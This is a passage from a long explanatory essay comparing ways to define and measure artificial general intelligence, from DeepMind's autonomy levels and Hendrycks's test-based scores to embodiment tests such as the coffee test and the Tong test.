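| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
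| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | An independent personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

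"Levels of AGI" rates ability and autonomy on separate scales because a more capable system can be given more autonomy but doesn't have to be. The owner of a fully self-driving car may still want to drive it for pleasure, to teach a learner, or because bad weather has made the sensors unreliable. Similarly, a laboratory could build an AGI and never let it act without a person's approval. The risk depends on both scales, since a model that only answers questions poses different dangers from the same model working alone.

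OpenAI's charter combines ability and autonomy by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems". Read literally, this would mean a model could be AGI when its owner leaves it to work alone but not when someone checks every step. The two scales of Morris and colleagues do not fully separate ability from autonomy either. A level 5 agent has to know when to consult people, which is one of the abilities they already require of an AGI.

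### How many tasks must reach the bar

To earn a level, a general system must reach the required percentile on "most" mental tasks, so its rating can depend on what share of tasks counts as "most". For example, a system might score at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 92 tasks out of 100 and at the 30th percentile on the other eight. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means a simple majority or 90% of tasks. If "most" means 95%, it is only an Emerging AGI, the same rating as ChatGPT in 2023, because its eight weak scores are also below the 50th percentile required for the Competent level.

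The rating also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose they split each of the eight weak tasks into three narrower ones, and the system scores at the 30th percentile on all 24. It now does well on only 79% of the 116 tasks, so the same system fails the 90% rule it passed before. Testers might also make some tasks compulsory, such as learning a new skill. If the system were weak at a compulsory task, it would stay at Emerging under any of these rules.

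Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. Their comments on the share are not entirely consistent. They write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to deny the system a level, but also that passing most of a future benchmark would be enough to grant one for practical purposes. Elsewhere they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too.

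This makes the levels hard to check, since two testers could both follow the paper and rate the same system differently. Todd calls the phrase "a wide range" of tasks vague and considers any threshold of generality for AGI ultimately arbitrary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to the grid's two columns because they make every system either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes several levels of generality instead.

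Morris and colleagues argue that nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, and that choosing the tasks needs many organisations and disciplines. They therefore propose a "living benchmark", with testers continually adding tasks. In their view, if a system kept passing while testers looked for its weaknesses, any remaining gaps would be too unusual to matter in practice. This is a reasonable way to choose the tasks, and it would make the test harder to train for. But it leaves open what share of the tasks a system must pass, and ratings from different years would be hard to compare if the tests had changed. The paper does not include such a benchmark, so for now the ratings rest on the judgment of Morris and colleagues.

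Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest measuring unevenness directly, which needs no pass mark. They convert each score into standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) above or below the human average. The spread of the results is the model's "jaggedness index". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above, for an index of 0.91, so the newer model was stronger and more even. Two tests are far too few to rate a model, and the calculation is only meant as an illustration. The index must also be reported with an average, because a system that is equally bad at everything scores 0, the best possible result.

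### Ten faculties

In March 2026, a DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg proposed a more definite list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

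The list partly reintroduces physical abilities, because the generation faculty includes motor control, meaning control of a body or a robot's moving parts. Burnell and colleagues do not specify how to combine the scores within a faculty, so it is unclear how much lower a system would score if it could not control a robot.

Their test has three stages:

1. The system does many tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. They should vary in format and in how hard people find them.
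2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. The testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten results make up its cognitive profile.

This human baseline is easier to beat than the levels paper's baseline of skilled adults, so a system could pass the median in all ten faculties without being a Competent AGI.

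Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that falls behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they write, would need further scrutiny to establish that it does, because no practical sample of people captures everything humans can do.

Under this approach, the result depends on how the imagined system's eight weak tasks are distributed across faculties. Suppose the 100 tasks are divided into ten per faculty, the percentiles now refer to the new sample, and a faculty's score is the average of its ten percentiles. If all eight weak tasks test learning, the system scores 43 for learning and falls below the median. If eight different faculties have one weak task each, its lowest score is 88.5 and it passes in every faculty. The approach therefore penalizes a missing faculty more than scattered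 gaps, which seems sensible because a system that cannot learn is more limited than one with a few isolated weaknesses.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose the separate parts. But if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They conclude that testers have to consider this problem separately for each test and, at the very least, give people who take the test the same tools.

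They think earlier proposals, including the scoring by human intelligence tests in *A Definition of AGI*, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own procedure was not ready to use, because good tests were scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the best existing tests were public. The profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on the data science website Kaggle to build the necessary tests. Researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

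### Hassabis's stricter definition

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, set a higher bar in an interview with Big Technology, defining AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The interviewer had told him that Sam Altman wished everyone could agree that AGI had already been reached. Hassabis disagreed and said that AGI should not become a marketing term.

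In February 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis told a summit in New Delhi that his definition of AGI had never changed, and he proposed an "Einstein Test", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, which reports on the Big Technology interview, gives some idea of what he means. He wants AI to come up with groundbreaking conjectures, as a new Einstein would, and not just solve them, or to be a Picasso or a Mozart in the arts. He expected AGI in five to ten years.

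Requiring "all" capabilities avoids having to choose a share of tasks, and the imagined system fails however testers count its weak tasks. But Hassabis compares AI with the best that humanity has produced in every field, which no single person could match. That standard is probably above level 4 on the grid, because very few of the top 1% of physicists match Einstein. Legg's definition, the things "that people can typically do", corresponds to level 2. These two DeepMind founders therefore use "AGI" for points at least two levels apart, and Legg could consider a system AGI years before Hassabis did.

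## Scoring AI with tests of human intelligence

In October 2025, 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks tried to provide a fixed list of abilities with marks for each, which DeepMind's levels had lacked. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI against that standard from 0% to 100%, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. The group included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising claims about language models. Todd presents the list as a more definite alternative to DeepMind's "wide range" of tasks.

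### The theory behind the tests

Scores on all kinds of mental tests tend to correlate, which is why psychologists speak of a g factor, but some correlate more strongly than others. For example, someone who can repeat a long string of digits will probably do well on other tests of short-term memory, but is somewhat less likely to do well at mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists give many tests to large numbers of people, use statistics to find clusters of closely correlated tests, and treat each cluster as evidence of an ability that its tests share.

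Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges these abilities in three layers. The g factor is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as tracing a path through a maze, are at the bottom. Two of the broad abilities are fluid intelligence (reasoning in unfamiliar situations) and crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge and skills). Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, cite studies in which fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while knowledge holds up for longer. This difference is one reason to treat them as separate abilities.

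Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025). Hendrycks's group calls it the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Kevin McGrew, a member of the group, helped develop the theory, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a different way to score AI, describes it in much the same terms.

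### Ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the theory's broad abilities and gave each of them 10% of the total.

| Domain (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
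| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit and learned methods cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information over a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
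| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Four of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning come from Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test taker has to work out which shape completes the pattern. The researchers use two private sets of these puzzles, which should keep them out of training data, and present them both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system gets no points below the median person's score, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two from the 90th percentile up. The other six points are for deduction, planning, adapting to a hidden rule that changes without warning (also part of the challenge in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games), and understanding what other people know. In one question testing the last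 of these, Mary carries a can of Pringles containing mouldy crisps to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

The tests of long-term memory storage measure recall after a delay. In one, a system reads a new 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. In others, it must reproduce a phone number or a limerick exactly, or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned two days before. The questions come in a new session, with tools such as internet search switched off, so that the system can't look back at the text.

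The human standard varies from test to test. On speed, a system is compared with the average well-educated adult, but full marks on the matrices require a result in the top 10% of people. A system can earn both points for science with top grades in two of three subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. A top grade often means doing better than about 80% of the pupils who sit the exam, so a typical graduate would probably score below 100%. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, writing that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not just anyone with a college degree. This standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, but still far below the 99th percentile of skilled adults at level 4 of DeepMind's scale.

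### Why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and a third of that gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. (An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.) GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but it did no better than GPT-4 in three domains, including speed and memory retrieval. It lost points on speed partly because it often thinks for a long time before answering. In memory retrieval, both models could list ideas quickly but got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

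In the third, long-term memory storage, both models scored zero on every test. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it does not learn from a conversation the way a person does. It can use what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but each new session starts with an empty window. *A Definition of AGI* describes this as a kind of amnesia that makes users explain everything again each time.

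Developers work around the problem with what the paper calls "capability contortions", such as putting an entire codebase into a very long context window or letting a model search for facts it cannot reliably recall. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that long contexts are expensive and don't work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns. Discounting these workarounds seems too strict if the question is whether a system is useful, because people also rely on notebooks and search engines. The DeepMind team that proposed ten faculties would test a system together with its built-in tools, so a model that kept good notes might do well on DeepMind's memory tests and still score zero on Hendrycks's.

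The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. When the paper came out, its authors thought a system was unlikely to reach 100% within a year. Nobody can check that forecast directly without new scores, and the 57% describes only what a model could do in 2025.

### The abilities left out

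Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes physical abilities that are not among the ten domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* lists smell, touch, psychomotor ability (making coordinated movements) and kinesthetic ability (sensing the position and movement of one's own body). The closest thing to a motor test is one point for moving a pointer quickly, which an AI can do with a virtual mouse. Other questions involve physical actions, such as which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but the system only has to choose the right path.

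Hendrycks and colleagues say they deliberately left out kinesthetic abilities and do not assume an AGI must have a body. They define AGI by cognition and use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This clarifies what their definition of AGI covers but does little to justify excluding physical abilities. They also attribute kinesthetic ability to a rival theory, Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences, although the theory they use includes it too.

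Hearing counts for a tenth of the score even though deaf people can be highly intelligent, so the fact that paralysed people can be highly intelligent doesn't by itself justify leaving out movement. If the four missing abilities were added as domains with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 57% to about 41%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* keeps a sensory and motor domain as one of only five, so a chatbot could lose a larger share of its score there.

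### How to average ten scores

The total is a simple average of the ten scores, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics add ten points regardless of its memory score. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it stores no memories. The paper compares a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. It includes the total only for convenience and recommends publishing all ten scores with it.

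Fourati wants a total that takes the weak parts into account. He argues that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so a system that fails completely at one of them can't be general. He uses a family of averages called power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Each s is a domain score between 0 and 1, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. If there were only two domains, with scores of 100% and 25%, the arithmetic mean would be 62.5%, the geometric mean 50% and the harmonic mean 40%.

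A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so by that measure GPT-5 would have made no progress over GPT-4. Fourati therefore calculates the average for every value of p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results as his "coherence" score. He used the early scores that gave GPT-5 58%.

| Model | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | p = −0.5 | Harmonic (p = −1) | Coherence score |
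|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% in this table, even though one of its scores is zero, because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million. This keeps the formula working when p is zero or negative. The floor has a large effect on the result, though he treats it as a technical detail. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its coherence score about 36%. The tests are much too coarse to distinguish a memory score of one in a million from one of 1%, so the 24% coherence score is partly a result of this choice.

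Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. That jump may be reasonable, since long projects depend on storing memories. But the geometric mean can give absurd results when Fourati applies it within a domain. GPT-4 gets 6% for general knowledge because it scored zero in culture, despite full marks in the other four areas. By the same calculation, a person who hears speech and rhythm perfectly but has no ear for music would get 6% for hearing.

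As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is fairly close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its score of about 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the questions are, and an easier set of puzzles might have produced scores closer to the arithmetic mean.

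His criticism of the arithmetic mean is more convincing than the number he proposes instead. The ten separate scores already show that GPT-5 lacks memory, without anyone having to decide how much a zero should lower the overall score.

### What a human test measures in a machine

Psychologists developed and checked these tests on people, and a score may mean something different for a machine. For example, GPT-4 got full marks for writing, including essays, but none for recognising letters, which involves questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry". A person who couldn't recognise letters couldn't write an essay, so for a child the letter test is a sign of progress in learning to read. GPT-4 failed it largely because language models process text in chunks, called tokens, that are usually longer than one letter, rather than because it hadn't learned to read.

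A person's test result also helps predict how they will do on tasks that were not on the test. Someone who does very well on Raven's matrices will probably do well on many other mental tests, and psychologists based the idea of general intelligence, or g, on that pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. The total score in *A Definition of AGI* does not measure g, even though it is based on a theory with g at the top. Estimating g requires knowing how results vary together across many test takers, whereas the AGI score only adds up one system's marks.

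Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why such predictions need their own evidence. He follows a view from educational measurement that each interpretation of a test's scores needs support, because a test is not valid or invalid in itself. A model's success on legal questions, for instance, might show general legal reasoning, or only an ability to answer questions when the relevant text is in front of it. Both descriptions fit the results equally well, but they predict different performance when a lawyer asks for research on current law. More questions of the same kind would not settle which is right. Reynolds mentions companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

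Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that success at on-the-spot reasoning, which predicts much about people, may not predict the same things about AI, so they treat the matrices only as a direct test of finding patterns, not as a guide to a system's overall intelligence. They define each domain by tasks and usually treat a good score on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They recommend rewording the questions to catch models that have trained on the answers.

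This reply works, but it makes the claim more modest. If each test shows only that a system can do that kind of task, then decades of research on people provide a sensible list of abilities to check but little assurance that the scores predict anything further. The paper cites research showing that many AI capabilities rise with the computing power used in training, so there may be something like a general factor among AI models. However, GPT-5 gained seven points over GPT-4 in on-the-spot reasoning and none in storing memories, so progress in one domain can be a poor guide to progress in another.

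### Equal weights

There is no obvious reason why speed should count as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that many other weights are possible, and say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth and because nobody knows how important each ability is in an AI. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but the choice affects the result. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing counted double, and 50% if the three memory domains counted double instead.

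Under equal weighting, how much an ability counts also depends on how the mind is divided into domains. Two of the ten domains concern long-term memory, so it makes up 20% of the total score. If those two were combined, it would make up about 11%. Other researchers who started from the same theory have divided the mind differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses five domains, and Jolakoski and colleagues reduce the ten to two, fluid and crystallized intelligence, for a mathematical model of how AI might affect human thinking.

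*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definitions, credits this one with setting a precise human standard and drawing on a century of test construction. It adds that supporters of the definition can't change the underlying theory to suit themselves, which makes the target harder to change. But they still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains, and combine the results, so the score is not as stable as the theory.

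These choices matter less for whether a system is AGI. The definition requires a score of 100%, and a system needs full marks in all ten domains to reach it, whichever of Fourati's averages is used and however the domains are weighted, as long as no weight is zero. GPT-5 fails on every version because it cannot store new memories. The weights and averages only change how far from AGI it appears to be.

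## Definitions that require a body

DeepMind's levels and the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues both define AGI by mental work alone. Researchers who object to this make two claims, often together. The first is that physical skill is part of what "general" means, so a machine that can draft a contract but can't wash a dish is not generally intelligent. The second is that general intelligence can't develop without a body, so a machine that never touches anything will always have gaps in its thinking. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) mentions both claims in one sentence, describing a body as either an essential route to AGI or part of its definition, but doesn't examine them.

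Whether a definition of AGI should include physical skill depends mostly on what people want to use the term for, but the claim that a mind needs a body is about how intelligence develops. A machine without a body that could do all the mental work people do would disprove that claim.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

The coffee test is based on a remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2007 that he doubted any robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, turned his remark into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. It must knock or ring, explain itself to the householder and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve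 it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. Adams and colleagues do not appoint a judge, but the householder seems the natural choice because the coffee has to suit her taste.

Adams and colleagues chose the coffee-making task because it combines vision, speech, planning and handling of unfamiliar objects, and because the robot has to discover the problems as well as solve them. Most ten-year-olds could do it in most homes after a week's practice. Adams and colleagues also thought it would be extremely hard to cheat. A robot might carry a database of every coffee machine on the market, but nobody could program its movements in advance for every kitchen. They argued that the only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn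 any similar household chore.

It is doubtful that passing the coffee test shows general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is AGI?*, an article for MIRI, writes that had he been a researcher in the 1960s, he might have taken a self-driving car for proof of AGI, because it acts alone at high speed in an unpredictable world. Google then built one with what he calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road beforehand. A robot could also learn to make coffee without general intelligence. Wang and Sun describe a robot model called GraspVLA that picks up objects reliably across changes in lighting, background and height, but can do nothing except grasp. A company that trained a robot in thousands of kitchens might likewise produce one that makes coffee almost anywhere but cannot make a bed. Failing the coffee test is therefore better evidence against general intelligence than passing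 is for it.

Goertzel proposed the robot student test in 2012. To pass, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as humans and earn a degree. The university judges the robot, and it already examines thousands of students a year and has some experience in detecting cheating. Because a degree takes years, the robot would also have to retain what it learned in the first year until the last.

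It is less clear how much of a body the student needs. Many people now take whole degrees online, and a program that did the same would arguably have studied "in the same way as humans" without physically moving anything. Adams, Goertzel and colleagues described a high school version without a robot. The machine appears as a cartoon figure on a big screen in a real classroom and receives the lesson as symbols rather than as sound and pictures. If it cannot recognise speech or gestures, hidden people may do that for it. The testers would mark it on its schoolwork, on how it gets on with teachers and pupils, and possibly on whether the other pupils learn more or less with it there. So the student test can be physical or almost purely mental, depending on how the school teaches.

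The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a more demanding standard in 2005, which he called the employment test. AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The passage appears in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* and includes a sample of 22 jobs. Nilsson (2008) uses the same sample in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, and notes that it comes from a list of more than 1,500. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

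Nilsson's test resembles the definition OpenAI wrote into its charter 13 years later, but his list explicitly includes physical work. About eight of the 22 jobs are plainly manual, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and hand packer. Another eight or so, such as paralegal, proofreader and computer programmer, could be done at a computer, and the rest, such as security guard, mix the two. An AI limited to desk work would score roughly 36% on this sample, coincidentally close to Dingel and Neiman's estimate that people could do 37% of US jobs from home. Counting kinds of job rather than workers gives geographers as much weight as cleaners, although there are far more cleaners.

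Nilsson first wrote that programs must perform the jobs, but further on in the same paper he asked only that they be able to, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. Morris and colleagues later adopted the same principle for DeepMind's levels. Under this principle, somebody has to judge an ability that no employer has put to use. Muehlhauser suggests a fixed list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. He concedes this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass them all, but he still prefers the employment test to the other two.

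### Five levels of embodied AGI

These tests are pass or fail. Nilsson's fraction can measure partial progress, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that follows a routine from one that adapts. Wang and Sun propose a scale to make this distinction. Like DeepMind's scale, it is modelled on the levels of driving automation. They define embodied AGI as embodied AI that interacts in a humanlike way and performs "diverse, open-ended real-world tasks at a human-level proficiency".

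| Level | What the robot can do | How far its skill extends | Comparison with driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as grasping objects | New surroundings, same task | Keeping a steady speed |
| 2 | Break an instruction into simple actions, such as grasping and then cutting | Similar tasks within a fixed set of skills | Parking |
| 3 | Many kinds of task, adjusting as instructions or surroundings change | Limited types of task; unreliable on entirely new ones | Long highway drives with a person watching |
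| 4 | Tasks it has never seen, using a good grasp of physical laws | Open-ended | Most driving, with a little human help |
| 5 | Almost anything people need in daily life, with an understanding of emotions and relationships | Open-ended | All driving, with no human help |

Higher levels also require more of the robot's senses and reactions. From level 3, it must hear as well as see and respond in real time. Level 5 adds four humanlike mental abilities. The robot must be self-aware, by which Wang and Sun mean that it has a lasting understanding of its own identity and aims. It must also grasp social relationships, have a growing memory for skills, and be able to update its knowledge from experience.

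Some of these requirements are odd for a robot that does housework. The memory requirements are reasonable, since the robot has to remember the layout of the kitchen from one day to the next. But it could cook, clean and repair the boiler without any sense of its identity. Wang and Sun are also inconsistent about these mental abilities. They write that humanlike cognition is essential at all five levels, but their table of requirements lists none below level 4.

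Wang and Sun do not specify how many tasks make a set diverse, how often the robot must succeed, which humans set the standard or who decides which level a robot has reached. Two laboratories could disagree about whether a robot was at level 2 or level 3 as easily as they could about DeepMind's levels.

### The argument that minds need bodies

Survey articles often trace the idea that intelligence needs a body to Alan Turing, but his 1950 paper gives it only limited support. *Embodied AI* (2025) credits the paper with the idea that intelligence is inherently linked to physical experience. In Turing's test, however, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose typing so that physical abilities would not count. Near the end of the paper he suggested giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as one would teach a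 child, but he also suggested starting with chess, and he recommended trying both. He added that nobody need worry too much about the machine's legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a much stronger case in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see, move about and survive, and very little time after that to produce language, mathematics and expert knowledge. He concluded that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine had them. He therefore thought AI researchers were wrong to start with reasoning. Brooks built insect-like robots that linked sensors to movements through layers of simple behaviours, without a central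 plan. They did not need a detailed internal map because they could sense their surroundings whenever they needed information. Nilsson's slides list these machines as "Rod Brooks's Creepy-Crawly Things", among the approaches whose success was still to be seen.

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and more than 20 colleagues used a similar argument to propose the embodied Turing test. To pass, an artificial animal must deal with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. Each species would have its own test, which might be building a dam for an artificial beaver or jumping through trees for an artificial squirrel. Zador's group argued that humans share most of their circuits for sensing and moving with other animals, and that building these first would make human-level intelligence a smaller step. Yoshua Bengio signed both this proposal and, two years later, the definition by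 Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires no body. The two are compatible because the embodied Turing test concerns the best way to build intelligence, not what AGI means.

The evolutionary argument establishes less than Brooks wanted. The time that evolution spent on movement suggests that movement is hard, which agrees with Moravec's paradox, but not that reasoning depends on movement. If it did, machines should have learned to handle dishes before they learned to pass law exams, but they learned to pass the exams first. Brooks could reply that these machines do not really reason, but that is a claim about the quality of their reasoning, which we can't judge from how long evolution took.

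*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023), written for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), offers arguments aimed at language models in particular. Tan and Jaiswal write that language is one interpretation of reality and always leaves something out. For example, the sentence "pork belly can be eaten" assumes that somebody has cleaned and cooked it and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. Listing every exception would make the sentence useless. Similarly, any explanation of how we know a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually rests on people having eaten bananas of that colour without coming to harm.

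This shows that knowledge of bananas began with somebody's bodily experience, but others can have the knowledge without the experience. Most people know that certain mushrooms are deadly without having eaten them. Tan and Jaiswal put the hidden assumptions about pork belly in writing, and a language model can learn them from the text.

They also argue that planning needs a body because abstract planning alone cannot account for physical limits, such as whether the ceilings along a route through a building are high enough and the floor can bear the weight. A planner does have to know these limits, but an architect who has never used a wheelchair can design a wheelchair ramp from other people's measurements.

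Their best argument concerns proof. There is no agreed test for AGI, so recognition will depend on whether researchers are convinced. Neither chess programs nor models that passed exams convinced them. Tan and Jaiswal predict that most discerning researchers will not be convinced until an AI has controlled a robot successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. In the real world, events happen at their own speed and nobody can reset them. Their prediction might be right even if a mind can develop without a body, since a practical test can be the most convincing one without being the only possible one. But Chen, Belkin and colleagues did not require a robot when they declared in February 2026 that language models were already AGI.

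### A body in a simulated world

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), researchers in Beijing, propose a test in *The Tong Test* that gives the machine a body that exists only in software. The name comes from the Chinese word for "general". They reject Turing's test because it is confined to language, gives only a pass or a fail and depends on how knowledgeable the judge is. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, had already described critics with a similar complaint about language, who found Turing's test too symbolic and not grounded in the physical world. He observed that they ended up asking for even harder tests.

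In the Tong test, an agent lives among objects and other agents in a virtual environment that keeps changing. Peng and colleagues define a task T by where it starts and where it should end:

$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}}), \qquad \phi = \{\, s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\; i = 1, \dots, k \,\}$$

Here s is a complete state of the simulated world, and each f is a feature of it that the tester cares about, such as the distance between two objects. Each t is the value that the feature should have, and k is the number of features. The symbol φ (phi) therefore stands for a set of states that are equally good for the task. For clearing a table, the features might be the number of cups on the table and the number in the sink. The target could then be any state with no cups on the table and three in the sink, wherever the chairs are. This lets testers set the same task even if the room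 is different each time. Features can also be social, such as where another agent believes an object is, so the same notation covers both moving a cup and correcting another agent's mistake about where it is.

Peng and colleagues also expect an agent to find tasks for itself. In one of the paper's examples, a household machine comes across a crying baby on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill beside a spilled cup of coffee. Without being told, it should comfort the baby and not throw the money away with the rubbish. It should also refuse if a small child asks for sharp scissors. Peng and colleagues conclude that a general machine needs values as well as skills, and they test for both. They want five features in all: an unlimited range of tasks, tasks that the agent sets itself, values that match people's, an understanding of cause and effect, and embodiment.

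The paper's argument for unlimited tasks is weak. It says that if 100 tasks are not enough to make a system general, then 101 are not enough either, and so on for any number. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. A tester also could not set infinitely many tasks. In practice, the tester would draw tasks at random from a very large supply and count successes, which still requires a pass mark. The paper sets out five levels of milestones, but Steven Novella, writing for the New England Skeptical Society (The NESS) in 2023, observed that it proposes features an AGI should have, not exactly an operational test.

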